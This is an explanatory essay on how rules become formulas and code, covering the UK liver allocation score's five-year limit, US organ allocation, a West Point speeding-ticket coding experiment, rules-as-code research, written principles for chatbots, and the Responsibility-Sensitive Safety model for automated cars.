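TBS = expected years alive with this liver − expected years alive without it, counting only the next five years

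The models use 21 facts about the patient, such as age and blood test results, and seven about the donor, so a patient's score changes with each liver. When a liver becomes available, a computer ranks everyone eligible and offers the liver to the person at the top.

### How forty years come to count as five

The words "counting only the next five years" matter more than any of the 28 variables. If each patient's lifespan were known exactly, the formula would be:

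score = min(years with transplant, 5) − min(years without transplant, 5)

If two patients would both die within days without a transplant, and a transplant would give one of them five more years and the other forty, both score 5 − 0 = 5. The second patient's extra thirty-five years don't count.

Younger patients can also score lower than older ones, because they tend to survive longer while they wait. These are two imaginary patients:

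| | Woman aged 30 | Man aged 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life without a transplant | 3 | 0.5 |
| Years of life with a transplant | 43 | 8 |
| Extra years in reality | 40 | 7.5 |
| Score | 5 − 3 = 2 | 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 |

The man gets the liver, though the woman would gain more than five times as much life from it.

The real score works with probabilities, but the effect is similar. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85 per cent of patients survive for five years after a transplant, so nearly every group has an expected survival of about 4.5 years within the limit. Because the first number in the subtraction is almost the same for everyone, the second decides the order. The score therefore mostly measures need, although officials presented it as a measure of benefit.

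The developers chose five years because they had good data for that period and not for longer ones. This was reasonable, since a forty-year forecast would have to rely on operations from decades ago. But the choice also determined how much a young person's later life counts.

Someone who cares most about preventing deaths on the waiting list could accept this result. After the scheme began, death rates on the list became roughly equal across age groups, and Olive McGowan, chief nurse of NHS Blood and Transplant, told BBC News that the service must prevent people from dying while they wait. However, a rule designed for that purpose would not need the model of survival after transplant, and its supporters would have to defend need rather than benefit as the goal.

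### Patients with cancer

Patients with liver cancer fared badly for a different reason. The developers had separate data on patients with and without cancer, so they fitted a separate model to each group. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023), published in *The Lancet*, criticised the score for predicting that a patient with cancer would survive longer on the waiting list than an otherwise identical patient without it.

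Suppose the waiting-list model predicts that a patient would live 1.5 years without cancer and 2.5 years with it. If the patient would live 4.5 years after a transplant in either case, the scores are 3 and 2, so the cancer diagnosis lowers the score by a third. In its first three years, apart from a suspension during the pandemic, the scheme rarely allocated livers to patients with cancer. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the cancer patients in the data were younger or healthier in other ways. Anyone could read the numbers in each model, but the fault was found only when someone ran simulated patients through both.

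A comment under their article summarises a reply in *The Lancet* in which Raj and colleagues argued that young patients with cancer often have more stable livers, and that early transplants can go badly for them because the cancer returns. That is a reason for some cancer patients to wait longer, but it doesn't make it plausible that cancer itself lengthens life.

NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the models in October 2022, four and a half years after the launch. According to its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, it changed the score again in May 2023, setting the weight on being a hospital inpatient to zero. That variable had been a statistically significant predictor of survival for patients without cancer, so the committees were willing to depart from the statistical estimates when they saw a reason to. They could have adjusted the effect of age in the same way.

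Monitoring probably caught the cancer problem sooner because it was an error by the scheme's own standards. Nobody intended cancer to count as good for survival. But younger patients' low scores followed correctly from the five-year limit, so a committee checking whether the score worked as designed would have found nothing wrong.

### A warning in 2015 and an investigation in 2023

Work on the scheme had begun by 2014, according to a witness statement to the Infected Blood Inquiry, a public inquiry into contaminated NHS blood products. In 2015, three years before the launch, a patient group warned through official channels that the limit "underestimates the gain in life years" for younger patients, and that long waits damage young people's chances of a career and a family. Narayanan and colleagues, who quote the warning, could not find out why the designers left the limit in place. After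 the launch, PSC Support, a charity for people with the liver disease primary sclerosing cholangitis, published a notice telling patients on the list to expect a letter explaining the new scheme.

The limit became a national story through Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis. In November 2023 the *Financial Times* reported that she had learned of the score by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it, no doctor could override it and there was no appeals process. She asked the health service to explain it and was repeatedly told that she wouldn't understand. She found an online calculator that the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison had built with his team, and used it to see how people like her scored. A liver specialist in Birmingham told the newspaper that no patient under 45, however ill, could score high enough to get priority.

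Meredith audited the formula by running it, without reading its text. Running a specification can be more useful than reading it for someone with one case to argue, and a public calculator costs very little.

The figures support her complaint but are less dramatic than the BBC's headline. Before the change, patients aged 26 to 39 waited 172 days on average, about 40 days longer than those over 60. That gap, rather than the wait itself, then became about four times as long, at 156 days. A 2024 modelling study in *The Lancet Healthy Longevity* found that the score predicted a larger benefit for some older patients who were not ill enough to join the list than for many severely ill younger ones.

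The evidence on whether the scheme has saved lives overall is less clear than either side suggests. Narayanan and colleagues accept that follow-up studies show it has, but suspect that some of the gain came from moving to a national list. In the ninety-month review, 6 to 12 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, depending on the year they joined, compared with 10 to 11 per cent before the scheme. The rate was clearly lower in the scheme's best years but no lower in its worst, and the pandemic disrupted part of the period.

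### The British review

In 2025 NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the scheme and surveyed patients and the public. Seven patient groups replied together in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They asked for peer review of the calculation, a reassessment of how it weighs age, and some consideration of quality of life on the waiting list. One patient who had a transplant at 27 had secretly planned suicide after waiting a couple of years. The score could not include such distress because it counts only whether people are alive.

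PSC Support's *NLOS* statement of September 2025 responds to the review's draft recommendations. The reviewers proposed a score based on need that would include quality of life and would not use age as an unadjusted variable. They also recommended an appeals process and a tool that people could use to calculate scores. PSC Support welcomed these proposals but complained that changes the scheme's advisers had agreed more than five years earlier were still not in use. It called for better computer systems as well as better decisions. A forum's decision to change a formula has little effect if nobody can update the software. The software can also change in ways no forum intended. In September 2019, an untested change made while updating the kidney and pancreas schemes altered, for eight days, which liver patients appeared as candidates.

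The medical director, Derek Manas, announced at the end of 2025 that the review was complete and the work was moving to implementation (Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*). Ian Rowe, a co-author of the critical paper in *The Lancet*, is one of the two people leading the work. The same bulletin reported that every organ advisory group now has patient partners, and that meetings are valid only if they attend.

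### A decade of argument about kidneys

The legal framework for American organ policy dates from the National Organ Transplant Act of 1984. Stanford HAI, a research institute, explains that the Act made transplantable organs national resources that nobody may sell. The Act also led to the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which writes the allocation rules. Federal regulations require the network to seek comments on its proposals and to reserve at least a quarter of its board seats for patients, donors and their families.

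David Robinson's *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes the history of the kidney rule. In the early 2000s a committee began looking for a replacement for the old rule, which relied heavily on waiting time. One of its proposals, life years from transplant (LYFT), was close to the British idea of benefit. LYFT estimated how much longer a candidate would live with a particular kidney than on dialysis, counting a year on dialysis as 0.8 of a year. Unlike the British score, it had no five-year limit.

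Suppose a 30-year-old would live 15 years on dialysis or 35 with a kidney, and a 65-year-old would live 5 years or 12. If each year on dialysis counts as 0.8 of a year with a transplant, their gains are about 35 − 12 = 23 and 12 − 4 = 8. Older patients could easily see that they would lose out. They objected at public meetings, and the committee dropped the plan. It then considered matching most kidneys to recipients within 15 years of the donor's age, until federal civil rights officials warned that this could break the law against age discrimination.

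The rule that took effect in December 2014 was a compromise. The 20 percent of kidneys likely to last longest go first to the 20 percent of candidates likely to live longest after a transplant. Waiting time still matters a great deal for most other kidneys. It now counts from the start of dialysis, so patients whose doctors were slow to list them are at less of a disadvantage. Patients whose immune systems would reject most kidneys get extra priority.

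Robinson told Marketplace that the habit of asking outsiders goes back to the 1960s, when the doctor Belding Scribner did not want doctors alone to decide who got dialysis. Narayanan and colleagues admire the process but note that it took a decade, during which a far worse system stayed in place. The process also did not correct a flaw in how kidney function was measured. Laboratories commonly estimated it with an equation that adjusted the result upwards for black patients, so these patients looked healthier than white patients with the same blood test and often joined the queue later. The network banned race-based estimates only in 2022, and then ordered hospitals to restore the waiting time that black patients had lost.

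### Explicit weights for lungs

For lungs, the network went further and published a weight for each goal. The lung composite allocation score, which took effect in March 2023, began with these weights:

| Goal | Points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Survival without a transplant, over the next year | 25 |
| Survival after a transplant, over five years | 25 |
| Help for people who are hard to match because of blood type, immune system or height | 15 |
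| Access: 20 for patients under 18, 5 for past living donors | 25 |
| Efficiency of getting the organ to the patient | 10 |

Before settling the weights, the network invited patients, doctors and the public to compare goals in pairs and say how much more one mattered than the other. A mathematical method then converted the answers into weights. For example, if someone considers the first of three goals three times as important as each of the others, the weights are 60, 20 and 20. The answers were advisory. The committee also simulated the effects of different weights and put its proposal out for public comment.

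These weights are easier to dispute than the British score. People can argue about whether 20 points for being under 18 is too many, whereas nobody wrote down how much the TBS should favour the old. Like the TBS, the lung score counts only five years after a transplant, but its explicit points for patients under 18 make up for some of what that leaves out.

Published weights can still mislead, because how much a goal counts also depends on how it is converted to a common scale, a step that resembles utility normalisation. Suppose survival after transplant and urgency each carry 25 points, but everyone on the list scores between 14 and 17 for survival and between 1 and 24 for urgency. Survival can then separate two patients by at most 3 points, while urgency can separate them by 23. The same thing happened in Britain, where the two models count equally in the subtraction but only one model's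 results vary much.

In early monitoring, the network found more lung transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, although transplants had already been increasing. It also found that, despite the consultation, people with blood type O, who can receive lungs only from type O donors, were getting fewer transplants than the designers had intended. The network changed the points for blood type in September 2023, about six months after the launch. Work on similar scores for kidneys and livers was still under way in 2025.

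### Why one argument came early and the other late

Both countries simulated their rules in advance, so simulation alone does not explain the difference. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a British comparison of the old system with allocation by need, utility and benefit. In that comparison, allocation by benefit reduced deaths on the waiting list and gave the population the most life-years. Totals like these can hide one group's losses, as they did for the imaginary grid. The American committee also looked at forecasts by age and race, so each group had a forecast it could object to. But in 2015 the British patient group predicted the harm to younger people from the five-year limit alone, so better forecasts would only have confirmed a warning the designers already had.

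Having patients on the committee might have helped. NHS Blood and Transplant states that the Liver Advisory Group, an expert body, wrote the current policy and that an internal group approved it. A patient on the committee can keep asking why the limit stayed, which isn't possible in a written submission. But the lung committee included patients and still misjudged the effect on people with blood type O.

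Stating the goal plainly may have delayed the argument in Britain. People who heard that livers would go to those who gained the most life had no reason to expect young patients to lose out. LYFT drew opposition early because its formula matched its name. For the argument in Britain to start sooner, officials would have had to explain both the goal and how they measured it, ideally with worked examples for patients of different ages.

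A legal duty to consult guarantees that people can comment, but in Britain the crucial comment came without such a duty. The American process also gave objectors somewhere to take a dispute, because the board could reject a proposal and civil rights officials had a statute to apply. No British body seems to have been obliged to answer the patient group in 2015. This difference in how objections were handled seems the most important, although a comparison of two countries cannot prove it, especially since the people who stood to lose were different. Older kidney patients are numerous and dialysis can keep them alive for years while they campaign, whereas young people with failing livers are few and have no equivalent treatment.

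Arguing over a rule before it takes effect does not ensure a fair result either. Hospitals in regions that expected to lose out went to court to stop the American network's 2020 change to its liver rules, which let organs travel further. Carollo (2023), reporting for the investigative newsroom The Markup, found that after the change, transplants fell sharply in some Southern and Midwestern states with high death rates from liver disease, while New York and California made large gains.

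Britain didn't save much time by settling the question quietly. Its scheme took about four years to go from early development to the first patient, less than half as long as the American kidney rule took. But the scheme's replacement was only starting to be implemented at the end of 2025, more than a decade after the patient group's warning.

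## An experiment in turning speed limits into code

The British liver score surprised patients partly because officials could measure "benefit" in more than one way. Speed limits also leave room for interpretation, even though both the limit and the driver's speed are numbers that a computer can compare. In 2013 four academics had 52 programmers write software to issue speeding tickets. Every program processed the same drive, and the results ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

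### Fifty-two programs for one drive

Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti presented the experiment as "Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?" at a conference on robots and the law. Hartzog is a law professor, and the other three taught at West Point, the American military academy. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point and had two weeks for the task. The speeds came from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius, and the researchers compiled the speed limits by hand. The drive was an hour-long commute and the programmers did not collaborate, according to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*.

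One group had to implement the letter of the law, and another its intent. A third received a detailed written specification and a spoken briefing on it. A computer scientist and an attorney had checked the specification for accuracy. Some students, particularly in the letter-of-the-law group, found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer probably would.

An imaginary minute of driving shows how such differences arise. A car records its speed once a second on a road with a limit of 30 miles per hour. It does 30 for ten seconds, 31 for the next ten, 30 for two, 33 for eighteen, 29 for five, 37 for five, and 30 for the last ten.

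| How the program counts | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One for every reading above 30 | 33 |
| One for each unbroken run of readings above 30 | 3 |
| The same, but a new offence needs five seconds at or below the limit first | 2 |
| One for each unbroken run above 30, using only every tenth reading | 1 |
| One for each unbroken run above 35 | 1 |
| One for each unbroken run above 40 | 0 |

A programmer could defend any of these methods, and none of them gets the car's speed or the limit wrong. The fourth uses fewer readings and misses both moments when the driver slowed down, so it counts one offence instead of three.

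The last two methods involve a tolerance. Police officers commonly overlook the first 5 or 10 miles per hour over the limit, but the students had no statutory guidance on whether to do the same. During the real commute, hills pushed the car over the limit even with the cruise control set exactly to it. A program with no tolerance therefore punishes people for something they can barely control, while one that ignores speeds up to 40 in effect raises the limit by a third.

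Deciding when one offence ends and the next begins was a newer problem. An officer with a speed gun usually takes one reading and writes one ticket, so legislators had little reason to settle the question. The students had a continuous record, so they had to settle it and also decide whether speeding for longer made the offence worse.

Shay and colleagues concluded that such choices could vary widely unless the legislature or the police took precautions, such as writing a software specification and testing the result. A specification may well make programs more alike, but whoever writes it chooses the tolerance. Agreement among the programmers would show only that they had followed the same instruction.

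The evidence is limited because the programmers were students with no legal training, the data covered a single commute and the tickets were not real. Professionals with a client might have asked more questions. According to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013), the researchers afterwards asked the students whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs. All said no except one, who would agree if she could build in a secret exception for herself.

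### Legal training does not remove the choices

*Code-ifying the Law* (Escher, Bilik and colleagues, 2024) tested an obvious remedy, which is to involve people with legal training. Fifteen teams each turned an excerpt from the American bankruptcy statute into an advice tool. Nine teams consisted only of computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student. The researchers recorded over 100 hours of work. Most of the tools gave wrong legal advice, including those from the mixed teams, and the participants did not notice the errors.

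The tools' mistakes also tended to make the law stricter than it is, so they were not just noise. People who used the tools would have faced a harsher bankruptcy law than the one Congress passed.

In an Australian experiment, people with legal training did the coding instead of computer scientists. Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding legislation*, had several of them encode the same parts of the Copyright Act 1968 over two weeks, then compared the versions. Checking the code against programming conventions, by hand and with software, made the versions more alike, but the coders still made different choices about how to interpret the Act. Because code can follow every convention and still misstate the law, Witt and colleagues distinguish this technical validation from legal alignment, which means that the code matches the statute as courts would read it.

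They accept that some problems can't be solved in advance. Copyright infringement, for instance, can depend on whether someone copied a "substantial part" of a work, and nobody can encode the answer before seeing the work and the copy. In *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches*, Burdon, Huggins and colleagues (2024) report that researchers more widely now question whether turning law into code is literal translation, as people who did the job used to believe.

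Another approach is to make the code readable enough for lawyers to catch mistakes. *Catala* (2021) introduced a programming language for this purpose and tested it on French lawyers, using a provision of American tax law. After a two-hour course, seven of them said they could certify that the code did exactly what the law required. The researchers had planted a bug in it, and two of the seven found it. *Catala* treats this as encouraging for such a short course and suggests that lawyers who knew the American provision would do better. The sample is also very small. Still, five of the lawyers vouched for a faulty program, which is worrying for anyone who hopes that publishing a formula will be enough for experts to check it on the public's behalf.

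Comparing programs with one another also has a limit, because it can reveal only the choices on which they differ. If every programmer had copied the same office habit, the programs would agree, just as two grid specifications that both leave out districts agree on every way of sharing the blackouts. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) recounts how researchers working with Catala on French housing benefits found interpretive "micro-choices" through legal analysis and interviews, not by comparing outputs.

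Having legislators do the encoding does not always help either. The European Union's technical rules for tachographs, the devices that record lorry drivers' hours, count a whole minute as driving if the minutes before and after it were driving. Someone in a queue who moves every other minute is therefore recorded as driving continuously. *Le Nozze di Giustizia* (2024), which examines European traffic regulations, warns that laws with numerical provisions are prone to similar unintended results, and that some of these could have gone unnoticed even in a law written as code.

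### Rules, standards and the person who writes the code

Legal theorists have long debated whether lawmakers should write rules or standards. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats this as a question of whether to settle a law's content before or after people act. "Do not drive above 55 miles per hour" is a rule, while "do not drive at an excessive speed" is a standard. The British requirement that self-driving cars be as safe as careful and competent human drivers is also a standard.

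Kaplow argues that a rule takes more work to write than a standard, because someone must find out in advance what speed is excessive on which road. A standard takes more work later, each time someone has to apply it or guess how a judge will. Rules therefore suit conduct that happens often, such as driving, and standards suit situations that are rare or varied.

Kathleen Sullivan's *The Justices of Rules and Standards* (1992) collects the political arguments for rules and for standards, including democratic arguments for each. Elected representatives can debate a rule openly and know how courts will apply it. But a standard makes the judge's weighing of interests visible, where a rule would conceal it. For example, a judge who decides that 50 miles per hour was excessive in fog has to explain why.

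Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) explains that every rule generalises about its purpose, so it will sometimes catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct. The standard example comes from a 1958 debate between the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller, which *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park* (2020) retells. A park bans vehicles, and someone wants to put up a truck there as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but it poses none of the risks that the ban exists to prevent. The students faced the same difficulty whenever a hill carried the Prius one mile per hour over the limit. Those who had to encode the law's intent needed to give their program a number and could not rely on an officer's sense of what the limit was for.

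This explains why a speed limit gave the programmers so much freedom. The number on the sign is a rule, but police enforcement is closer to a standard, with officers deciding which drivers to stop. When programmers turn that practice into code, Hartzog told Ars Technica, "all of the enforcement has to be put in before implementation of the law".

The programmer therefore has the power of a legislator and the discretion of a judge, but does not have to win a debate or write a judgment. A student whose code ignored speeds up to 40 did not have to persuade anyone beforehand or explain the choice to drivers afterwards, so in Bovens's terms there was an actor but no forum.

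People can also choose openly to leave a gap between a rule and its enforcement. *Inside Baseball* (2026) finds a deliberate gap of this kind in the automated system that now judges disputed pitches in American baseball. The rulebook defines the strike zone by the batter's body, from just below the kneecap to the middle of the torso. The system uses fixed percentages of the batter's height, from 27 to 53.5 per cent, so two players of the same height have the same zone even if one has much longer legs. Some players will be worse off, but the league published the percentages, and players had seats on the committee that approved the system.

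### Citron's argument about policy made in code

An American government agency that wants to make or change a binding regulation must normally publish a proposal, invite comments and respond to the important ones. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), the legal scholar Danielle Citron argues that turning regulations into software can bypass this process. Programmers alter a regulation when they translate it into code, by mistake or because they must fill gaps, and the software then decides real cases. The altered version works as a new regulation that nobody proposed or had a chance to comment on.

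In a well-known example, Colorado's system for administering welfare benefits asked people applying for food assistance whether they were "beggars", a term that, as Escher and colleagues note, appears in neither the law nor the supplementary guidance. They add that such systems are often closed to inspection and seldom include a way to appeal, so applicants may not be able to tell that software has changed the law.

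Australia's "Robodebt" scheme also relied on an assumption about time, like the students' choice of how often to sample, and it did more damage. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the scheme took annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. If someone earned 26,000 Australian dollars in the first thirteen fortnights, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other thirteen, the scheme would treat her as earning 1,000 dollars every fortnight, so she would appear to owe money back. The government issued false debts to large numbers of people this way. Escher and colleagues cite research that found the developers could have used standards that lawyers and officials had proposed, but preferred an efficient design that saved the government money.

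One objection to Citron is that officials have always altered policy while applying it. A caseworker who misreads a regulation also makes a new rule for the people she serves, and American agencies may issue guidance on what their regulations mean without inviting comments. Mistakes in code are even easier to correct, because a line of code affects everyone in the same way and one correction fixes every future case, while a mistaken caseworker is hard to find among thousands. Citron's point still holds, because an official who gets one line wrong misjudges everybody at once, and the correction comes only after somebody has traced the mistake to the software.

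An agency could not consult the public on every line of a large program, but most lines make no difference to who gets a ticket or a benefit. It can find the lines that do by running several versions of the program on the same cases, and consult only on those. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) applies this idea to law in general, comparing formalizations by the decisions they encode. A police authority could run the 52 programs on a thousand past journeys, see that tolerance and what counts as a single offence accounted for most of the variation in tickets, and ask the public about those two choices.

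An authority usually pays one contractor for one program, rather than having 52 to compare, so nobody sees the alternatives and the contractor's choices look like the only possible reading of the law. Paying two or three teams to encode the same provision separately would cost more, but it would reveal the choices on which they differed, though not the assumptions they all shared. Someone with authority would still have to settle the disagreements. According to Robohub, Shay and colleagues cautioned against leaving such decisions to outside contractors. They wanted a standards body for automated enforcement and code that stays open to examination.

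### Written rules for AI

Developers who give a chatbot written principles, as in Constitutional AI, seem to avoid encoding altogether. The principles stay in ordinary language, so there is no tolerance or sampling rate to hide. Most of them are standards in Kaplow's sense, since what a principle such as "avoid harmful advice" requires is settled only when the model applies it to a request.

The 52 people couldn't agree on what a speed limit implies, so models are unlikely to agree on what "harmful" implies. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Luxi He and colleagues, tested this with 5,000 scenarios from a collection of real chatbot conversations. A panel of interpreters judged whether responses complied with written principles, and they often read the same principle differently. Two remedies borrowed from law made the judgments more consistent: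 rewriting ambiguous principles, much as an agency revises a regulation, and giving the interpreters rules for reading them, like the settled maxims courts use.

Consistency has the same limit for AI models as it did for the students with the written specification. If a developer rewrites the definition of "harmful" until every model interprets it the same way, the models will apply that interpretation reliably, but the developer will have chosen it.

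Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, is more hopeful about ordinary language. He argues that judges and AI models do similar work. Past decisions constrain a judge as training data constrains a model, and both need values to choose between answers that fit the past equally well. Legal theorists have studied for a century how to bind such decision-makers to democratic choices in situations that legislators did not foresee. Caputo draws on Ronald Dworkin, who held that judges should read the law in light of the principles that best justify it. He also draws on Cass Sunstein, who stressed reasoning by analogy between cases, since people who disagree about principles can often still agree on a particular case.

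When a judge rules that a driver's speed was excessive, her reasons are public, a higher court can overturn her, later judges have to follow or distinguish her decision, and parliament can replace the standard with a numerical limit. Accountability under a standard depends on all of these checks, which AI developers have yet to supply. A chatbot can give reasons when a user asks, but no institution has to review them, and the same question tomorrow may get a different answer.

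Kaplow's analysis suggests that developers should settle more questions in advance. A system that answers the same kind of question millions of times is like a busy road, so the effort of working out a precise rule is small per use. Rare and unforeseen requests would still need a standard.

For those, case-based reasoning, one of the methods Caputo discusses, seems more promising than a longer list of principles. A developer would publish decided cases alongside each principle, and the model would reason from them. A user who thought a refusal was wrong could then point to a published case that went the other way, as lawyers do when arguing about standards. Whoever chose the cases would have much of the power that the students had over the tolerance, so the developer would also have to disclose who chose them and which cases they rejected.

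## Formal safety distances for automated cars

The West Point students' programs judged a drive that had already happened, but the software in an automated car has to apply its rules while driving, when misjudging a safe distance can kill someone. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a formal safety specification, accompanied by a proof, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The researchers, who worked at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance technology, presented RSS as a mathematical interpretation of the duty of care, the legal principle that people must take reasonable care when they do things that could harm others.

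### A promise about blame

The model expresses five rules mathematically. A driver must not hit someone from behind and must not cut in recklessly. A driver must not insist on the right of way, so one with a green light must still brake for a car stuck in the junction. Drivers must be careful where they cannot see far, and they must avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another one.

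RSS specifies a safe distance for each kind of encounter. When the actual distance falls below it, the situation is dangerous and each road user has a "proper response", which usually means braking or ceasing to drift sideways. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that nobody will collide if everybody responds properly. They don't expect everybody to do so, and a car in the middle of a busy motorway can't stop a neighbour from swerving into it. For a single car they therefore promise only that it will never cause an accident. RSS holds a road user responsible for an accident if they failed to make the proper response.

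So the car will not be to blame for a crash, but people may still get hurt in one. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a pedestrian waiting at a red light while a car approaches on green. If she steps out while the car still has room to stop, it must stop. If she steps out later and the car hits her, "the vehicle is not responsible", so it may approach at normal speed. The car may also assume that a child hidden behind a parked car won't run into its path. In some crashes nobody is clearly responsible. If the car in front swerves round a stationary vehicle at the last moment, an automated car that kept its proper distance may have no room to swerve too and will hit the stationary vehicle.

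Human drivers make similar assumptions, because anyone who expected a child behind every parked car could hardly drive through a town. Courts judge afterwards whether those drivers were careful, but RSS needs a numerical definition of careful driving in advance. For a pedestrian standing in a residential street, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a response time of half a second and an acceleration and braking rate of 2 metres per second squared (m/s²). She could then move 50 centimetres before stopping, so a car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around her. If she needed a second to respond, the radius would be 2 metres. Whoever sets the response time therefore decides how slowly a pedestrian can react and still be protected.

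### How far behind the car in front

The rule against hitting someone from behind has the simplest formula. The rear car must keep at least this distance from the car in front (or zero, if the result is negative):

d = v_r·t + a·t²/2 + (v_r + a·t)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and t is the response time, or how long the rear car takes to start braking. The formula allows for the worst case, in which the rear car speeds up during that time at a rate of up to a. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b_min, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most b_max. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, and the third gives its braking distance. The last term subtracts the distance the front car covers while it stops.

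Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, about 45 miles per hour, with t = 1 second, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car travels 21 metres in the first second, reaching 22 metres per second, and needs another 60.5 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

The proof that this is enough has two steps. First, if b_min is lower than b_max, the gap is smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, so a rear car that starts at the safe distance and responds properly cannot hit the front one. Second, the same reasoning applies each time a safe gap becomes dangerous, so the proof covers the whole journey. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked this part of RSS with a theorem prover, software that accepts a proof only if every step is valid, and confirmed that the cars do not collide.

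The proof holds for any values that meet its conditions, so each row of this table is equally "safe". The last column assumes 5-metre cars that all keep exactly the minimum gap.

| What changes | Gap at 20 m/s | Gap in seconds | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.5 m | 2.8 | 1,170 |
| Rear car brakes harder (b_min = 6) | 36.3 m | 1.8 | 1,740 |
| Rear car responds faster (t = 0.5) | 40.4 m | 2.0 | 1,590 |
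| Front car may brake harder (b_max = 10) | 61.5 m | 3.1 | 1,080 |
| Front car may stop dead (b_max = ∞) | 81.5 m | 4.1 | 830 |

Raising b_min from 4 to 6 lets almost 50% more cars use the road. That matters to commuters and to people who live beside the traffic, but the proof doesn't include a comparison of this benefit with the extra risk. The choice is partly factual, because engineers can measure how hard a car brakes. But designers also have to decide the worst conditions b_min should cover, such as worn tyres or a wet road. Suppose they set it to 6 and the rear car keeps a gap of 36.3 metres, but it can brake at only 4 in the rain. If the front car brakes at 8, the rear car could hit it at about 28 miles per hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that the parameters can differ for wet or icy roads, which helps if the car recognises the conditions.

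Nobody can know b_max, since the rear car can't inspect the brakes of the car in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat the choice of value as a tradeoff. A high value matches reality more often, but makes the car drive so defensively that it obstructs traffic. A value of infinity, they say, "does not allow a normal flow of traffic". They judge what is reasonable partly by how people already drive, including how closely they tailgate. They reject a rule that would require a gap of about 45 metres at 30 metres per second because motorway drivers commonly keep much less.

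The value of b_max also determines who is to blame. Suppose the front driver sees a dog and brakes at 10 m/s², when the formula allowed for 8. The rear car kept its 56.5 metres and responded properly, but it can brake at no more than 4 m/s², so it may hit the front car at about 14 miles per hour. Under RSS, the front driver responded improperly by braking too hard and is responsible unless the rear car could have swerved safely. This differs from the everyday rule, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues quote as common sense, that being hit from behind is not your fault. If the regulator had set b_max to 10 m/s², the rear car would have kept another 5 metres and avoided the crash.

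Vision Systems Design's *Mathematical formula for autonomous vehicle safety developed by Intel and Mobileye* (2017) reported a claim by Intel, which had recently bought Mobileye, that a car in a "Safe State" cannot cause an accident, whatever other vehicles do. The RSS paper warns that if the front car brakes harder than b_max, the proof breaks down and there might be an accident. Both statements are true only because of how RSS defines causing an accident, much as the choice of a default decided whether the grid controller had harmed anyone. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) objects that RSS doesn't explicitly consider the philosophical notion of responsibility, and so cannot assign responsibility for what has already happened.

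### Who sets the numbers

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye argue that regulators should set the parameters, because these determine what any driver, robotic or human, may assume about others. They wanted discussion of them to begin early. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) adds that the rules can reduce comfort, progress and fuel efficiency, and suggests adapting them to different countries and driving cultures. That would be a reason for each country to debate its own values.

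A working group at IEEE, the international engineers' association, published the standard IEEE 2846 in April 2022, according to IEEE's *WG* page. The standard lists the assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in situations such as following a car or passing a pedestrian. Slides that IEEE (2022) released just before publication present it as the only standard in its field with a framework for acceptable risk, but they show symbols instead of values. One assumption is that a vehicle in front will not brake harder than β_max, and each developer has to decide what β_max is.

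Under the standard, developers should consider behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", defined as technically possible and happening at a credible or measurable rate. The working group's review of 30 technical documents found pedestrians averaging 1.5 metres per second at one type of crossing, joggers reaching 4 metres per second in a laboratory, and a jaywalker's maximum of 12.4 metres per second, which is faster than nearly any sprinter. Two companies could therefore follow the standard and plan for very different pedestrian speeds. An IEEE *Recommended Practice for the Application of Assumptions on Reasonably Foreseeable Behavior* now covers ways to identify numerical values for these assumptions, so the guidance is closer to specifying numbers.

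IEEE describes the group's members as carmakers, suppliers, transport companies, universities and governments. The list does not mention organisations that represent pedestrians or cyclists, although the standard includes both as objects with speeds and accelerations. A ballot group votes on drafts, which provides a way to object, but mainly for people who already know what a safety-related model is.

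When the slides appeared, IEEE could find only two such assumptions in any regulation. A German rule lets automated cars assume that the vehicle in front will brake at no more than 10 m/s², which in the example above means a gap of 61.5 metres. The other is in UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping systems, which control a car within its motorway lane. The regulation treats any braking by the system above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre, and so distinguishes braking that should normally be expected from braking that shouldn't.

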